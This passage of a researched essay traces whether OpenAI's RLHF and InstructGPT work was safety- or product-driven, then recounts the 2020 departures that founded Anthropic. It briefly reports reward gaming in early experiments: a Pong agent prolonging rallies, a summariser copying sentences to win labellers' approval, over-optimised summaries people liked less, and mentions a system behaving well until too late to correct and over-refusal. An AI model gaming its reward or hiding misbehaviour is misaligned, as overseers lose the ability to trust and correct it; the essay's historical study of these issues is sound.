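In the example, the loss is 0.31 if the person chooses A and 1.31 if the person chooses B. The surprising choice, B, has the higher loss, so it moves the two scores further towards the human judgment.

Step 4 needs a safeguard. The reward model has seen only a limited range of text, and its scores become unreliable outside that range. A language model that simply chased high scores would find strange answers that the reward model overrates. Researchers therefore subtract a penalty for drifting away from the original model:

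total reward = r(answer) − β log [π(answer) / ρ(answer)]

Here π is the probability that the model in training gives the answer, ρ is the probability that the original model gives it, and β sets the strength of the penalty. If β is 0.1 and training has made an answer 1,000 times more likely, the penalty is 0.1 × log 1,000, or about 0.69, which cancels most of a one-point gain in score. The average of the logarithm over the model's answers is the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, a standard measure of how much two probability distributions differ. When OpenAI's researchers removed the penalty while training a model to write cheerful text, the model produced strings like "easily easily easily".

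### The experiments of 2017 to 2020

The first experiments used simulated robots and Atari games rather than language. In *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences* (2017), Christiano, Leike and colleagues showed people pairs of video clips, each one or two seconds long, of a robot or game. People chose the better clip, usually within five seconds. The program learned from these choices alone, without access to the task's real score.

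On eight simulated robotics tasks, a program trained on 700 human comparisons nearly matched one trained on the real score. Seven Atari games were harder, even with 5,500 comparisons each. The program did better than standard training on Enduro, a driving game, because people gave it credit for any progress towards passing other cars. It never got past the first level of Q*bert, perhaps because short clips of that game are confusing. The researchers also used 900 comparisons, made in under an hour, to teach a simulated robot to do backflips, a task that had no scoring formula.

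"Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences" reports an early example of the problem that RLHF is supposed to solve. When the researchers collected all the (simulated) judgments at the start of training instead of throughout, a program playing Pong sometimes learned to avoid losing points but not to score any, which led to extremely long rallies. They were motivated partly by concerns about misalignment between people's values and AI systems' objectives, and the simulated robot they trained to do backflips had no obvious commercial use.

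OpenAI and DeepMind, its partner in the 2017 experiments, continued their work on Atari games the next year. *Reward learning from human preferences and demonstrations in Atari* (Ibarz, Leike and colleagues, 2018) added recordings of expert play to the comparisons. In seven of nine games, the resulting program beat one that only imitated the experts.

OpenAI's researchers then applied the method to GPT-2. In *Fine-Tuning Language Models from Human Preferences*, Ziegler, Stiennon and colleagues (2019) used the 774-million-parameter version and asked workers to choose the best of four texts. They used 5,000 such choices to train one model to continue stories cheerfully and another to continue them with vivid physical description. People preferred the first model's continuations to the original model's 88% of the time, and the second model's 86% of the time.

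Summaries went less well. After 60,000 choices, the model had become what Ziegler and colleagues called a "smart copier", which skipped greetings and other preamble and then copied whole sentences. Workers preferred its summaries of Reddit posts to human-written ones 96% of the time, but they slightly preferred the post's first three sentences to the model's summaries. The researchers didn't quite want a model that copied, and they suspected that workers rewarded it because checking for copied sentences was a quick way to judge accuracy. Copying did help accuracy. Of the model's Reddit summaries, 26 of 30 were accurate, compared with 8 of 30 from a model trained only on human examples.

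A worse mismatch occurred when a code change accidentally reversed the sign of the reward, so the model was trained to get the lowest ratings. Workers had been told to rate sexually explicit text very low, and the model soon wrote nothing else, whatever the prompt. The bug also reversed the drift penalty, which kept the text fluent. The researchers were asleep and discovered the problem only after training had finished.

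Stiennon, Ouyang and colleagues (2020), in *Learning to summarize from human feedback*, fixed the quality problem mainly by working more closely with the people who compared summaries. They trained these workers, answered their questions in a chat room and checked their judgments throughout. On a sample of pairs, workers agreed with researchers 77% of the time, about as often as researchers agreed with each other. The team collected 64,832 comparisons of summaries of Reddit posts and used them to train smaller models of the same type as GPT-3.

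People preferred the summaries of a 1.3-billion-parameter model trained this way to human-written ones 61% of the time. For a model ten times larger, trained only on human examples, the figure was 43%. Part of the advantage came from the new models writing longer summaries, but after adjusting for length, people still preferred a 6.7-billion-parameter model's summaries about 65% of the time. In another test, the team pushed an early version too hard towards high scores. Its summaries improved at first and then got worse, until higher scores went with summaries that people liked less.

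Stiennon and colleagues published in September 2020, three months after the API launch, so the date alone does not show that their work was independent of the product. However, the method and several of the researchers came from the 2019 project, and the team cited long-term concerns about misaligned AI as part of its motivation. They argued that more powerful systems may make mistakes that are subtler and more dangerous than the easily spotted ones in a summary.

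### Christiano's and Amodei's reasons

Paul Christiano, who worked on all three of the main human-feedback projects, later explained why. He thought the simplest plausible way to align advanced AI was to have people judge a system's actions and train it to take the ones they rated highly. He expected the basic version to fail eventually, because people cannot always tell whether an action will have good consequences, and a system might behave well until it was too late to correct it. He hoped to fix these failures with more elaborate methods, such as having AI systems help people judge.

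Before 2017, most machine-learning researchers Christiano spoke to thought human judgments were too expensive to use for training AI, so they had little interest in the method's deeper problems. The 2017 experiments showed otherwise. Collecting 5,000 comparisons took about five hours of work, worth roughly $36 at the US minimum wage, while the computing for an Atari game cost about $25.

Christiano's chronology also supports an earlier date. He tried the method on a language model in mid-2017 with his colleague Alec Radford, but the prototype was not promising enough to pursue. Geoffrey Irving, who joined OpenAI that year, started a larger team on language models in 2018, and its work led to the 2019 paper. OpenAI began its research on human feedback for language models before it had a for-profit arm, and about three years before it had a language model for sale.

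Amodei's interest in larger language models came partly from the same research. In 2019, he told the journalist Karen Hao that the aim was a language model people could talk to and give feedback to. GPT-2's predecessor had been too limited for a meaningful conversation about human values. If Hao's account is right, alignment research was one reason OpenAI built the bigger language models that became its first product. Safety work would then have influenced the product, which is the opposite of what the dividing-line claim describes.

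Christiano wrote his explanation after ChatGPT's success, in reply to critics who said that RLHF had made AI more profitable and so sped up dangerous progress. He therefore had a reason to stress his concern for safety. But the 2017 paper, written before ChatGPT existed, gives a similar explanation. The critics were also mostly complaining about RLHF's effects, and it could have become very profitable even if its inventors were not trying to make money.

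Ziegler and colleagues started their research on human feedback without a product. They pursued it because they thought it would help make language models more capable, particularly in dialogue, as well as safer. Christiano recalled that the 2020 project polished the method until it "seemed to be production-ready", after which some of the team began applying it to OpenAI's products.

### OpenAI's need for money in 2019

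One reply is that OpenAI was already short of money in 2019. It formed its for-profit arm that year to pay for computing, and was seeking investment from Microsoft while it released GPT-2 in stages. Hao reports that a few OpenAI researchers flew to Seattle in April 2019 to show Bill Gates an enlarged version of GPT-2. Gates was the only holdout among those at Microsoft considering the deal, and wanted a model that could read books and answer questions about them. The demonstration persuaded him just enough for the investment to go ahead. OpenAI was therefore using GPT-2 to attract an investor while it was studying how people might abuse the model.

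Safety work that began before the API could still have been partly commercial. A company that expects to sell language models has good reason to study how people might misuse them and to make them do what users ask. Solaiman and colleagues wrote in 2019 that developers would have to design future products with malicious users in mind. Even the ban on commercial use in OpenAI's agreement with its partners would suit a company that hoped to sell the model.

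That last suspicion does not fit OpenAI's decision in November 2019 to publish the full GPT-2 for anyone to download, which left it with little to sell. If OpenAI had staged the release to protect a future product, it would have been better off withholding the largest version, as it did with GPT-3 a few months later.

The reply mainly affects the timing test, where it applies only to the work from 2019. The 2018 misuse report, the 2017 experiments and the first attempt to train a language model on human feedback all came before the for-profit arm, so the reply does not apply to them.

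The counterfactual test also becomes harder, because it relies on OpenAI's conduct before it had a product. From 2019 on, OpenAI was seeking investors, so its conduct is a poor guide to what a lab with no interest in revenue would have done. Its conduct in 2017 and 2018 is a better guide, but its models were then so weak that there was much less to make safe.

The other two tests are largely unaffected by this reply. The content of the early research still suggests it wasn't aimed at a product, since Atari games and backflips met no commercial need. As for who asked for it, neither Christiano nor Amodei was responding to a customer. Christiano had been writing about the idea since 2015, and Amodei, then his manager, persuaded him to use real human judgments instead of simulated ones.

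Money may still explain how the research grew. Training the 6.7-billion-parameter summariser took about 320 GPU-days, and the comparisons took thousands of hours of paid work. OpenAI probably could not have kept paying for experiments of that size without outside investment. If so, investors helped fund alignment research that its researchers had started for other reasons.

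## The case for a later date: InstructGPT and customers who preferred it

When OpenAI opened the API in June 2020, its researchers had been training models on human judgments for three years, but the GPT-3 that customers used had learned only to predict text. In January 2021 OpenAI first offered customers a version trained to follow instructions, and a year later it made such models the default. On this view, the rules and filters of 2020 did not involve alignment research, and customers began to influence that research only in 2021 or 2022, after it had produced a model they liked better.

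From then on, anyone paying for alignment research at OpenAI could justify it by the API's traffic as well as by a belief in its long-term value, which had been the only justification before.

### From beta to default

Plain GPT-3 was awkward to use. Jan Leike, who took over OpenAI's alignment team in early 2021, gave an example reported in *OpenAI says its making progress on “The Alignment Problem”* (Kahn, 2022). If a user told GPT-3 to explain the moon landing to a six-year-old, it might respond with similar requests, such as one to explain the big bang. This is a reasonable guess at how a web page would continue, but it is no use to a customer. Failing to do what the user intended would count as both an alignment problem and a product defect.

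Developers could get around the problem by putting worked examples in front of each request. This took practice, and it cost money because OpenAI charged for input as well as output.

The January 2021 beta was a first attempt at a better model, trained only to imitate human-written answers, without reinforcement learning. Customers seldom typed plain instructions into GPT-3, presumably because it so often failed to follow them, so the researchers could not start from customers' prompts. Instead, they paid contractors to write instructions, some based on the uses that developers had described when they applied to join the API's waitlist. Once the beta was running, customers supplied the instructions themselves.

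When OpenAI removed the waitlist in November 2021, it put these "Instruct Series" models first in its list of the year's API improvements. According to VentureBeat's *OpenAI rolls out new text-generating models that it claims are less toxic*, they handled about half of the API's traffic before OpenAI made them the default. Customers could still choose GPT-3.

### How OpenAI trained InstructGPT

Long Ouyang, Jeff Wu and colleagues described the work in *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback*. They hired about 40 contractors through the freelance site Upwork and the data company Scale AI, using a screening test to find people who were good at recognising harmful text. These labellers worked on prompts they had written themselves and prompts that API users had typed into the Playground while trying the Instruct beta. Users repeatedly saw a notice that OpenAI might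 train on what they typed. The researchers did not use text from customers' live applications.

The three stages of training followed OpenAI's earlier RLHF work, except that labellers ranked four to nine answers to each prompt instead of picking the best. The reward model had 6 billion parameters.

| Stage | Labellers' task | Training prompts from labellers | Training prompts from API users |
|---|---|---|---|
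| Imitation | Write an answer | 11,295 | 1,430 |
| Reward model | Rank four to nine answers | 6,623 | 26,584 |
| Reinforcement learning | None | 0 | 31,144 |

Ranking saved time because ranking four answers in effect gives 6 comparisons between pairs, and ranking nine gives 36. The roughly 33,000 prompts in the second stage therefore produced between about 200,000 and 1.2 million comparisons. OpenAI's 2020 project on summaries had collected about 65,000.

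API users supplied 11% of the prompts in the first stage, 80% in the second and all of them in the third. The first figure slightly understates their share because the researchers sometimes made several training examples from one labeller's instruction. Without a product, OpenAI could have paid for more invented prompts, but it would have had to guess what people wanted from a language model.

Ouyang and colleagues had some evidence that such a guess could go badly. Public collections of language tasks lean towards classification and question answering, which are easy to score. Those tasks made up only about 18% of what API customers did, while open-ended writing and brainstorming made up about 57%. The researchers fine-tuned GPT-3 on two of the public collections, FLAN and T0, and compared the resulting models with InstructGPT. Labellers preferred InstructGPT's answers 78% of the time against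 the FLAN model and 79% against the T0 model. The test favoured InstructGPT because it used the kind of prompt InstructGPT had trained on, but this was also the kind that paying users sent.

The product also influenced the standard for a good answer. In the final evaluation, labellers who couldn't decide between two answers were told to pick the one they would rather get from a customer assistant. During training, labellers had put helpfulness to the user ahead of truthfulness and harmlessness. The researchers reversed that order for the final evaluation, and wrote that truthfulness and harmlessness were what they really cared about.

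A company focused on sales might well have trained for helpfulness first. The researchers explained that the reverse order would have forced them to decide when a model should refuse a request, a question they left to later work. They also worried that a model trained to refuse might turn down harmless requests, and that different applications would need different limits. These are technical difficulties, but customers would also complain about them.

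### Better answers, mixed results on safety

Labellers preferred the largest InstructGPT model's answers to GPT-3's 85% of the time. Both models had 175 billion parameters. When the researchers began GPT-3's prompts with worked examples, as an experienced developer would, the figure fell to 71%. Labellers preferred even the smallest InstructGPT model, with 1.3 billion parameters, to GPT-3. That result mattered commercially as well as scientifically, because a model less than a hundredth of the size costs far less to run.

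The test was probably a little unfair to GPT-3, since users had written the prompts for Instruct models. But the results hardly changed when the researchers used prompts that customers had sent to GPT-3, or new labellers who had produced none of the training data.

On truthfulness and harm, the results varied more:

| Measure | InstructGPT compared with GPT-3 |
|---|---|
| Made-up information in tasks such as summarising, where the answer should use only the text supplied | 21% of answers, against 41% |
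| TruthfulQA, a test of whether models repeat common falsehoods | Small improvement, except in the 1.3-billion-parameter model |
| Toxic text when the prompt asks for respectful language | About 25% less |
| Toxic text when the prompt makes no such request | About the same |
| Toxic text when the prompt asks for it | Much more |
| Two tests of social bias, Winogender and CrowS-Pairs | No improvement |
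| Sexual or violent text, or abuse of protected groups, on customers' prompts | No significant difference; rare in both models |

InstructGPT improved most at following instructions and sticking to the source, which customers would notice, and least on bias, which most customers would never measure. This fits the idea that the product drove the research, although any team that trained for helpfulness first would probably have got similar results.

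The rows on toxicity also show that the safety customers were getting depended on what they requested. InstructGPT was better than GPT-3 at being polite when asked, and also at being offensive when asked. This was an improvement for developers with good intentions but a new problem for OpenAI's misuse reviewers, and OpenAI said it would keep reviewing applications and filtering text.

### The alignment tax and the cost of training

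Training on customers' prompts made the models worse at some standard academic tests, including translation and the reading-comprehension tests SQuAD and DROP. Researchers call this kind of loss an "alignment tax". OpenAI had a practical reason to worry about it, because people are less likely to adopt a safer model if it is worse at their task.

The solution was to keep reminding the model of its original training. Ouyang and colleagues kept the score and drift penalty of the earlier experiments and added another term:

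objective = average (score − drift penalty) + γ × average log π(text)

Here "text" means passages from the data OpenAI had used to train GPT-3, and π(text) is the probability that the model being trained assigns to such a passage. If the model gets worse at predicting ordinary writing, π(text) falls and so does the total. The weight γ sets how much the total falls. With γ at zero, the model learns only from customers' prompts.

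The extra term reduced the losses on all the tests. InstructGPT overtook GPT-3 on HellaSwag, which asks a model to choose a sensible continuation of a passage, but still trailed GPT-3 on DROP, SQuAD and translation. The researchers also tried raising the drift penalty, but this considerably lowered the model's scores from the reward model and never fully restored its performance on DROP or SQuAD.

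InstructGPT was inexpensive by the standards of large models. Training GPT-3 had taken 3,640 petaflop/s-days, where one petaflop/s-day is the work of a machine that performs a million billion operations a second for a day. For the largest InstructGPT, the imitation stage took 4.9 petaflop/s-days and training with reinforcement learning took 60, together less than 2% of GPT-3's total. Those figures exclude the labellers' pay and failed experiments, but the researchers said the whole cost was still a fraction of what OpenAI had spent on GPT-3.

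Ouyang and colleagues concluded that, at least for OpenAI's customers' tasks, spending more on alignment was better value than training larger models. A manager with no interest in the long-term risks of AI could accept that argument. OpenAI's earlier human feedback experiments couldn't have supported it in the same way, because they didn't involve customers' tasks.

### What customers were choosing

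The 85% figure measures the preferences of labellers, who had to guess what the person who wrote each prompt wanted. There is less evidence about customers' preferences. In its March 2022 account of running the API, OpenAI wrote that developers "overwhelmingly prefer" InstructGPT, but it gave no numbers. Leike told Kahn and VentureBeat that customers who had tried the models preferred them.

The share of traffic is more useful, because until January 2022 customers used the Instruct models only if they chose them. Half is a lot for an optional beta. The other half still went elsewhere, perhaps because developers had built applications around GPT-3 and didn't want to rewrite prompts that worked. A few heavy users could have raised or lowered the figure.

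Customers also had reasons to switch that had little to do with safety. *New GPT3 Impressive Capabilities*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, explains that Instruct models needed shorter prompts and fewer attempts, and that a customer could often replace the largest model with a smaller one at a tenth of the price. It estimates that a savvy user might cut costs by a factor of 10 to 50.

OpenAI's chief scientist, Ilya Sutskever, told VentureBeat that "from a simple market perspective" the safer, more aligned models were doing much better. That may be right, but OpenAI sold better instruction-following and safety together, so we can't tell from the traffic how many customers would have paid for fewer toxic answers alone. Kahn thought most businesses wanted a trustworthy model once its performance was good enough. That is plausible for a company whose clients use its chatbot, but less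 so for someone drafting advertisements.

Another complication is that the models that became the default in January 2022 had not gone through the paper's full RLHF process. OpenAI disclosed this in a footnote, which said the models were trained on the same feedback data with a "similar but slightly different training method". Many outsiders missed the footnote. *Update to Mysteries of mode collapse*, a LessWrong post from November 2022, corrected its author's months-long assumption that text-davinci-002, the leading Instruct model at the time, was a product of RLHF.

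OpenAI then reported that it had trained text-davinci-002 to imitate answers written by people and answers from other models that labellers had rated 7 out of 7. It trained text-davinci-003, which it released in November 2022, using reinforcement learning against a reward model. So human feedback reached customers in stages: written demonstrations in January 2021, then highly rated answers from models, and finally RLHF.

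By that time OpenAI was openly describing the improvements as a response to customers. In a notice to developers, which Karhade reproduced in *OpenAI released GPT-3 text-davinci-003*, it presented the model as better at things "we've heard are important to you as developers", including producing higher-quality writing, following more complex instructions and generating longer texts. Two years earlier, OpenAI had limited the length of GPT-3's output to prevent misuse.

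### OpenAI's two accounts of its motives

In March 2022, OpenAI wrote that the InstructGPT models were "not originally motivated by commercial considerations" and that it had built them to make progress on long-term alignment problems. If that is accurate, customers' enthusiasm for the models was a lucky result of the work, not the reason OpenAI did it.

The statement has some support. Ouyang and colleagues described InstructGPT as a project of the alignment team and part of the research programme that began with the 2017 experiments. They also defended working on current models on research grounds. This work did not face the difficulties of superhuman models, but it let them learn quickly which techniques worked.

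Still, OpenAI had advertised something similar when it launched its first product, telling developers in the launch post that they could improve the API's performance on particular tasks "by learning from human feedback provided by users or labelers". OpenAI revised the post that September, so it may have added the sentence a few months after the launch, but either way the sentence came before the Instruct beta. OpenAI was presenting human feedback as a selling point before it published its 2020 paper on summaries, or at the latest within weeks of it.

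Peter Welinder, OpenAI's product head, co-wrote both the launch post and the later InstructGPT paper. The product work that grew out of the 2020 summaries project began inside the alignment team and later moved to a separate team under Ryan Lowe.

The two statements can both be true. In the launch post, OpenAI offered customers a way to tune a model for their own tasks, while InstructGPT was a general model that followed anyone's instructions. The launch post shows that OpenAI expected human feedback to be worth money, but it does not show that this expectation started the research, which was already three years old. The 2022 statement does not settle whether InstructGPT was product-driven, since "originally" allows for commercial motives that arose later, and a company has reason to attribute a profitable model to its principles.

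The 2022 statement fits the evidence better on the origin of RLHF, but the launch post is the better guide to the 2020 decision to turn RLHF into something customers could use. The post implies that OpenAI had a commercial interest in alignment research from the first day of the API. This weakens the case for a later date, because OpenAI had anticipated the preference that customers may have shown only in 2021 and 2022.

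InstructGPT probably affected budgets at OpenAI, since a model that customers prefer gives a company a reason to hire more alignment researchers. But there is no direct evidence of this. Hilton's estimate of 30 alignment researchers in 2022 is a single figure, so it cannot show how much the team grew after InstructGPT succeeded.

OpenAI expected safety and profit to overlap only partly. It warned that more powerful systems would often take longer to evaluate and align, which would mean giving up immediate chances to earn money, and it promised to invest in safety even then. If customer demand came to pay for alignment research in 2022, safety work that delayed revenue would be the hardest to fund.

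### Would the market have produced RLHF anyway?

Even if no one at OpenAI had cared about long-term alignment, customers would still have complained that GPT-3 ignored instructions and insulted people. Some critics of the researchers behind RLHF argue that whichever company came first would have fine-tuned its models for much the same kinds of safety, because consumers and regulators would have demanded it. They point to Microsoft, which restricted its Bing chatbot, known as Sydney, in early 2023 after it alarmed the public.

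Christiano largely agrees about the outcome, and was "pretty skeptical that no one else would do RLHF". He wrote that his team had worked on it before it mattered much commercially, and that someone else would have done it once it did. He thought the most likely world without RLHF was one where cruder methods worked just as well. OpenAI's sales give this some support, since for most of 2022 customers were happy with Instruct models trained by imitation.

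One critic replied that RLHF was far from inevitable, because between GPT-3 and ChatGPT no other lab focused on making models more capable had built its own RLHF system except Anthropic, which employed many of the same people. Christiano had suggested that John Schulman, a reinforcement-learning specialist at OpenAI, would have done it regardless. The critic objected that Schulman also cared about safety, so his example was weak evidence of what a purely commercial lab would do. The critic also took Microsoft's Sydney chatbot as evidence that cheaper training was not good enough for a product, but this relied on a guess about how Microsoft had trained it, and others in the discussion thought Microsoft had simply trained it badly.

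Even if the market would have produced RLHF, that would not explain why OpenAI did. Product demand would then be a sufficient cause, able to bring about the result on its own, but not necessarily the actual one. A leaking roof will lead a homeowner to call a roofer sooner or later, but it doesn't explain a booking the homeowner had already made last month to put in insulation.

OpenAI's researchers had their own reasons for working on RLHF in 2017, before the company had a product. Christiano's version of the counterfactual argument is consistent with this, since he says that others would have done the work *later*. The argument does affect how much depended on the researchers' motives. If companies selling models would have arrived at similar fine-tuning by 2022 or 2023, concern about advanced AI mainly brought the work forward by a few years and perhaps led to a more general method than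 a company in a hurry would have chosen.

The argument also applies only to alignment research that customers would notice and pay for, which leaves out experiments on supervising a model whose answers nobody can check.

### ChatGPT as a later date

If the turning point came when customers discovered that they liked aligned models, ChatGPT is a candidate as well as InstructGPT. OpenAI released ChatGPT in November 2022, ten months after making InstructGPT the API's default. UBS analysts estimated that ChatGPT had 100 million monthly users by January 2023, while InstructGPT's direct customers were tens of thousands of developers.

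It isn't clear how much of ChatGPT's success came from alignment research. One of Christiano's critics thought RLHF was almost the only substantial difference between ChatGPT and GPT-3, and so deserved most of the credit. Christiano considered RLHF's contribution modest. He thought ChatGPT succeeded because OpenAI had trained it to talk directly to ordinary users and made it easy to try, when most people didn't know how good language models had become. He also pointed out that OpenAI had made its models considerably more capable since 2020.

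Even on Christiano's account, ChatGPT put more pressure on safety work than the API had. Most people who read the output of OpenAI's models had previously received it through developers, whom OpenAI could require to filter the text or have someone check it. When ChatGPT gave someone a false or offensive answer, OpenAI was plainly responsible. OpenAI also had more to lose commercially, because ChatGPT drew its largest rivals into the market. Karen Hao reports that Google's leaders treated ChatGPT as a "code red" threat to their business.

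A strict definition of the technique also favours this date. Connor Leahy of EleutherAI, an independent research group, told VentureBeat in January 2022 that InstructGPT was one of the first uses of RLHF in something consumers would encounter. Like most people, he was relying on the paper, but OpenAI did not put a general-purpose language model trained with full RLHF on general sale until text-davinci-003, released in the same month as ChatGPT.

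## The case that commerce drove safety researchers out: the departures to Anthropic

Six months after OpenAI opened the GPT-3 API, seven of its senior staff, including the heads of research and policy, resigned together. Selling a product can reduce a company's safety work as well as add to it. OpenAI could train better filters and hire more people to review applications, but it could not easily replace the people who had set the direction of its safety research. If commerce drove them away, the launch may have harmed that research more than it helped.

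The order of events makes it plausible that commerce drove safety researchers out. OpenAI's founders had promised research free of the need to earn a financial return. In June 2020 the company launched a product, and in December the departing researchers said their new project would concentrate on research. Dario Amodei, who led them, had just written a memo contrasting companies that sell products with companies that work for the public good. He had reportedly also demanded that the safety team be able to veto product releases, and OpenAI had refused.

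The main difficulty with this case is that reporters have traced the quarrels behind the split back to 2017, and most of those they can date happened before the API opened.

### The seven who left

OpenAI announced Amodei's departure on 29 December 2020. It wrote that he and "a handful of OpenAI colleagues" were planning a project that would probably focus "less on product development and more on research". The leavers had told OpenAI this about their plans, which are not quite the same as their reasons for leaving. Altman wished them well and said he looked forward to working with them for years. Earlier that month, Amodei had told staff that both sides wanted safe artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that could match people at most intellectual work.

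The staff meeting ended less warmly than the announcement implies. Kevin Roose, a journalist who interviewed more than 150 people about the split and its background, described it in The Atlantic in September 2026. 龙's *一场改变AI格局的决裂！OpenAI与Anthropic的隐秘恩怨往事* and 量子位's *好多瓜！Altman与Dario闹掰内幕给我看爽了* (2026) summarise his report at length in Chinese. On a video call, Amodei told the company that he and six others were leaving to start an organisation devoted to AI safety. Jack Clark, who ran policy, typed "I love you all" into the chat. Then all seven screens went black because OpenAI had removed them from the call, closed their email and Slack accounts, and locked their laptops remotely.

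| Leaver | Work at OpenAI |
|---|---|
| Dario Amodei | Vice president of research |
| Daniela Amodei, his sister | Managed engineers and recruiting; co-led the early language-model project |
| Jack Clark | Policy director |
| Jared Kaplan | Physicist who studied scaling laws, formulas that predict how models improve with size, data and computing |
| Sam McCandlish | Scaling laws |
| Tom Brown | Lead author of the GPT-3 paper |
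| Chris Olah | Interpretability, the study of what happens inside a neural network |

Nearly a dozen other employees followed the Amodeis out of OpenAI, according to a March 2026 *Wall Street Journal* article by Keach Hagey and Berber Jin, republished by To Vima. Neuron Makers, a website whose account is somewhat sympathetic to Amodei, calls the group "a functioning organization, not a disgruntled individual". Christiano also left OpenAI in early 2021, but not for Anthropic.

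"Safety researchers" is a loose description of these people. Five of the seven co-authored the GPT-3 paper, and Amodei had pushed OpenAI towards large language models. His 26-page internal essay from 2017, "Big Blob of Compute", argued that machine intelligence was mostly a matter of scale. His team also worked on RLHF. When they left, OpenAI lost people who had studied the dangers of its product and people who had built it, several of whom had done both.

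The two sides negotiated what they called "the Divorce". According to Roose, OpenAI let the leavers recruit its staff for a few weeks, but then they could not poach anyone for a year. They could also take some internal research documents. Both sides agreed not to disparage each other, so the friendly statements of December 2020 are very weak evidence of why the group left. The franker accounts came years later, when the two companies were rivals.

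### Safety and commercialisation

Anthropic has built its brand on the claim that it is safer than its competitors, especially OpenAI, and Hagey and Jin accept that worries about safety were part of the reason its founders left. According to 量子位, Amodei wrote to colleagues in 2019 that OpenAI's progress on safety might be temporary and that commercial pressure would probably override it. He wrote this a year before OpenAI had a product, so he did not invent the concern to market Anthropic.

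Z Finance's *Anthropic创始人的“抽象”B面* (2026), a Chinese translation of an article in The Information, reports that before OpenAI began training GPT-3, Amodei's safety team feared the model might reach AGI. Their fear delayed Microsoft's investment by several months. Amodei also introduced reviews for "information hazards", knowledge that could do harm if it spread, and made much of his team's code and many of its Slack channels private, while OpenAI was still encouraging its staff to share their research openly.

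GPT-3 turned out to be far from AGI. Nobody knew beforehand what a model that size could do, so the group's caution wasn't foolish, but it may have lost them some credibility with colleagues. One colleague told Roose that Amodei would declare a course of action morally right and treat "because safety" as a way to win any argument. This infuriated people outside the safety teams.

The investment led to another dispute. OpenAI had promised in its charter to stop competing with any more safety-conscious project that came close to building AGI, and to help it instead. That might well mean a merger, so Amodei wanted a guarantee that Microsoft could not veto a sale of OpenAI. In 龙's summary of Roose's report, Altman told Amodei that Microsoft had refused. Amodei believed Altman had either given up the guarantee to close the deal or never asked for it, and had then lied. According to 量子位, Altman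 at first agreed to deal with the matter, but failed to get the guarantee into the contract and let Amodei think he had discussed it with Microsoft. Altman says he does not remember the dispute.

Of the reported quarrels, this one shows most clearly how commerce could threaten a safety commitment, because a promise to step aside for a rival is weaker if an investor can block it. But the investor arrived in 2019. Neuron Makers also dates OpenAI's commercial turn to that year, when the company capped investors' profits and tied itself to Microsoft's cloud, so even a sympathetic version of the commercial explanation starts before the API.

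OpenAI never accepted that it had put sales ahead of safety. Its December announcement quoted Altman as saying that the company's focus on research, especially safety research, "has never been stronger". OpenAI also gave Mira Murati, who had led the API's rollout, a new role that included safety. Whether that strengthened safety work or made it secondary to products is partly a matter of opinion, but the researchers who left would presumably have said it put products first.

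### Distrust of Altman and Brockman

According to 龙's summary of Roose, Amodei left because he had decided that OpenAI's leaders, particularly Altman, could not be trusted with a technology as powerful as AGI, not because of money or rank. He thought Altman was two-faced and manipulative, and Brockman was reckless and power-hungry.

The oldest major grievance dates from the autumn of 2017, when Elon Musk was pulling back from OpenAI and the lab needed money. Page Hedley, a policy adviser, gave a presentation on how OpenAI might help prevent an AI arms race by coordinating between companies and governments. According to Hagey and Jin, the presentation gave Brockman the idea that OpenAI could raise money by selling AGI to the nuclear powers on the United Nations Security Council. Amodei thought selling it to Russia and China would be close to treason, and he considered quitting.

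Other reporters describe the "Countries Plan" slightly differently. PC Gamer's *OpenAI reportedly kicked around an 'insane' plan to pit world leaders* quotes The New Yorker's version, in which OpenAI would have played world powers off against each other, perhaps in a bidding war. IBTimes UK's *OpenAI Reportedly Considered Deals With China and Russia and Courted Kanye West* (2026) relays The Atlantic's report of a plan for access to future AGI that involved the United States, China and Russia. OpenAI told The New Yorker that the description was "ridiculous". It told The Atlantic that it had briefly considered becoming an international project but had never considered selling AGI to any country.

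The three investigations appeared in different publications but may have relied on some of the same people, so their agreement may be weaker confirmation than it seems. Jack Clark, for example, criticised the plan in The New Yorker after five years at Anthropic. Roose cites five people who knew of the plan. He also has stronger evidence, a December 2017 email in which Amodei warned Brockman, Ilya Sutskever and other executives that the plan could intensify an arms race and lead to human-rights abuses. The email shows that Amodei objected at the time and on ethical grounds, though it can't prove that OpenAI would ever have sold anything.

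Amodei saw another breach of trust in 2018. He agreed to stay if Altman promised that Brockman and Sutskever would not be in charge, and Altman did. Amodei then learned that Altman had told the same two men they could fire him as chief executive if they thought he was doing a bad job. The promises don't strictly contradict each other, since being able to fire a chief executive is different from running the company, but it is easy to see why Amodei felt deceived.

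Relations got worse early in 2020, when Altman called the Amodeis into a conference room and accused them of plotting against him. In Hagey and Jin's account, he said they had encouraged colleagues to send the board negative feedback about him, and that another executive had told him this. Daniela Amodei fetched the executive, who knew nothing about it. Altman then denied having said it, and the Amodeis began shouting.

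The New Yorker's account, quoted in thezvi's *OpenAI #16*, draws on notes of the meeting and says Altman alleged a "coup". Altman replied that this was not quite how he remembered it and that he had accused the pair only of "political behavior". The confrontation very probably happened, since both publications describe it in the same order, but how serious the accusation was is less certain. Amodei had begun recording occasions when he thought Altman had misled him, and such a record will tend to leave out occasions when Altman was straightforward.

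### Power and credit

Hagey and Jin add that the two camps were also fighting over control and credit. When OpenAI's work on language models began to look promising, Brockman wanted to join it, but Dario Amodei, then research director, wanted to keep him out. Altman lobbied on Brockman's behalf, and Daniela Amodei, who led the project with Alec Radford, offered to step down rather than have Brockman on it. At a staff meeting, Dario listed reasons to exclude Brockman, including that Radford did not want to work with him, which mortified Radford. Brockman stayed off the project.

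Amodei also felt that others took credit for his work. He was annoyed when Brockman, who had contributed less to the charter, discussed it on a podcast, and angry in 2018 to learn that Altman and Brockman were going to meet Barack Obama without him. In November 2019 Altman agreed to make him a vice president and emailed the board that he would get the same publicity as Brockman and Sutskever. In return, Amodei agreed "not to denigrate projects he doesn't believe in that others want to bet on". This clause can be read as restraining either a difficult colleague or a critic, and Altman did not specify in the email which projects he had in mind.

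By March 2020 relations among the executives were so bad that Altman asked them to review each other in writing. Brockman accused Daniela Amodei of abusing her power by creating bureaucratic processes to get her way. Altman saw the review beforehand and called it "tough but fair". She rebutted it point by point, and Brockman at one stage offered to withdraw it. Hagey and Jin do not specify what the processes were. If they were safety checks, this was partly a dispute about safety.

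The Decoder's *Anthropic reportedly views itself as the antidote to OpenAI's tobacco industry approach* notes that Hagey is Altman's biographer and that her report contains evidence for the safety explanation as well as for personal slights. Her article does not argue Altman's side, and the conference-room story reflects badly on him. She and Jin interviewed people at both companies, and many of the details about Brockman's grievances could only have come from people close to him.

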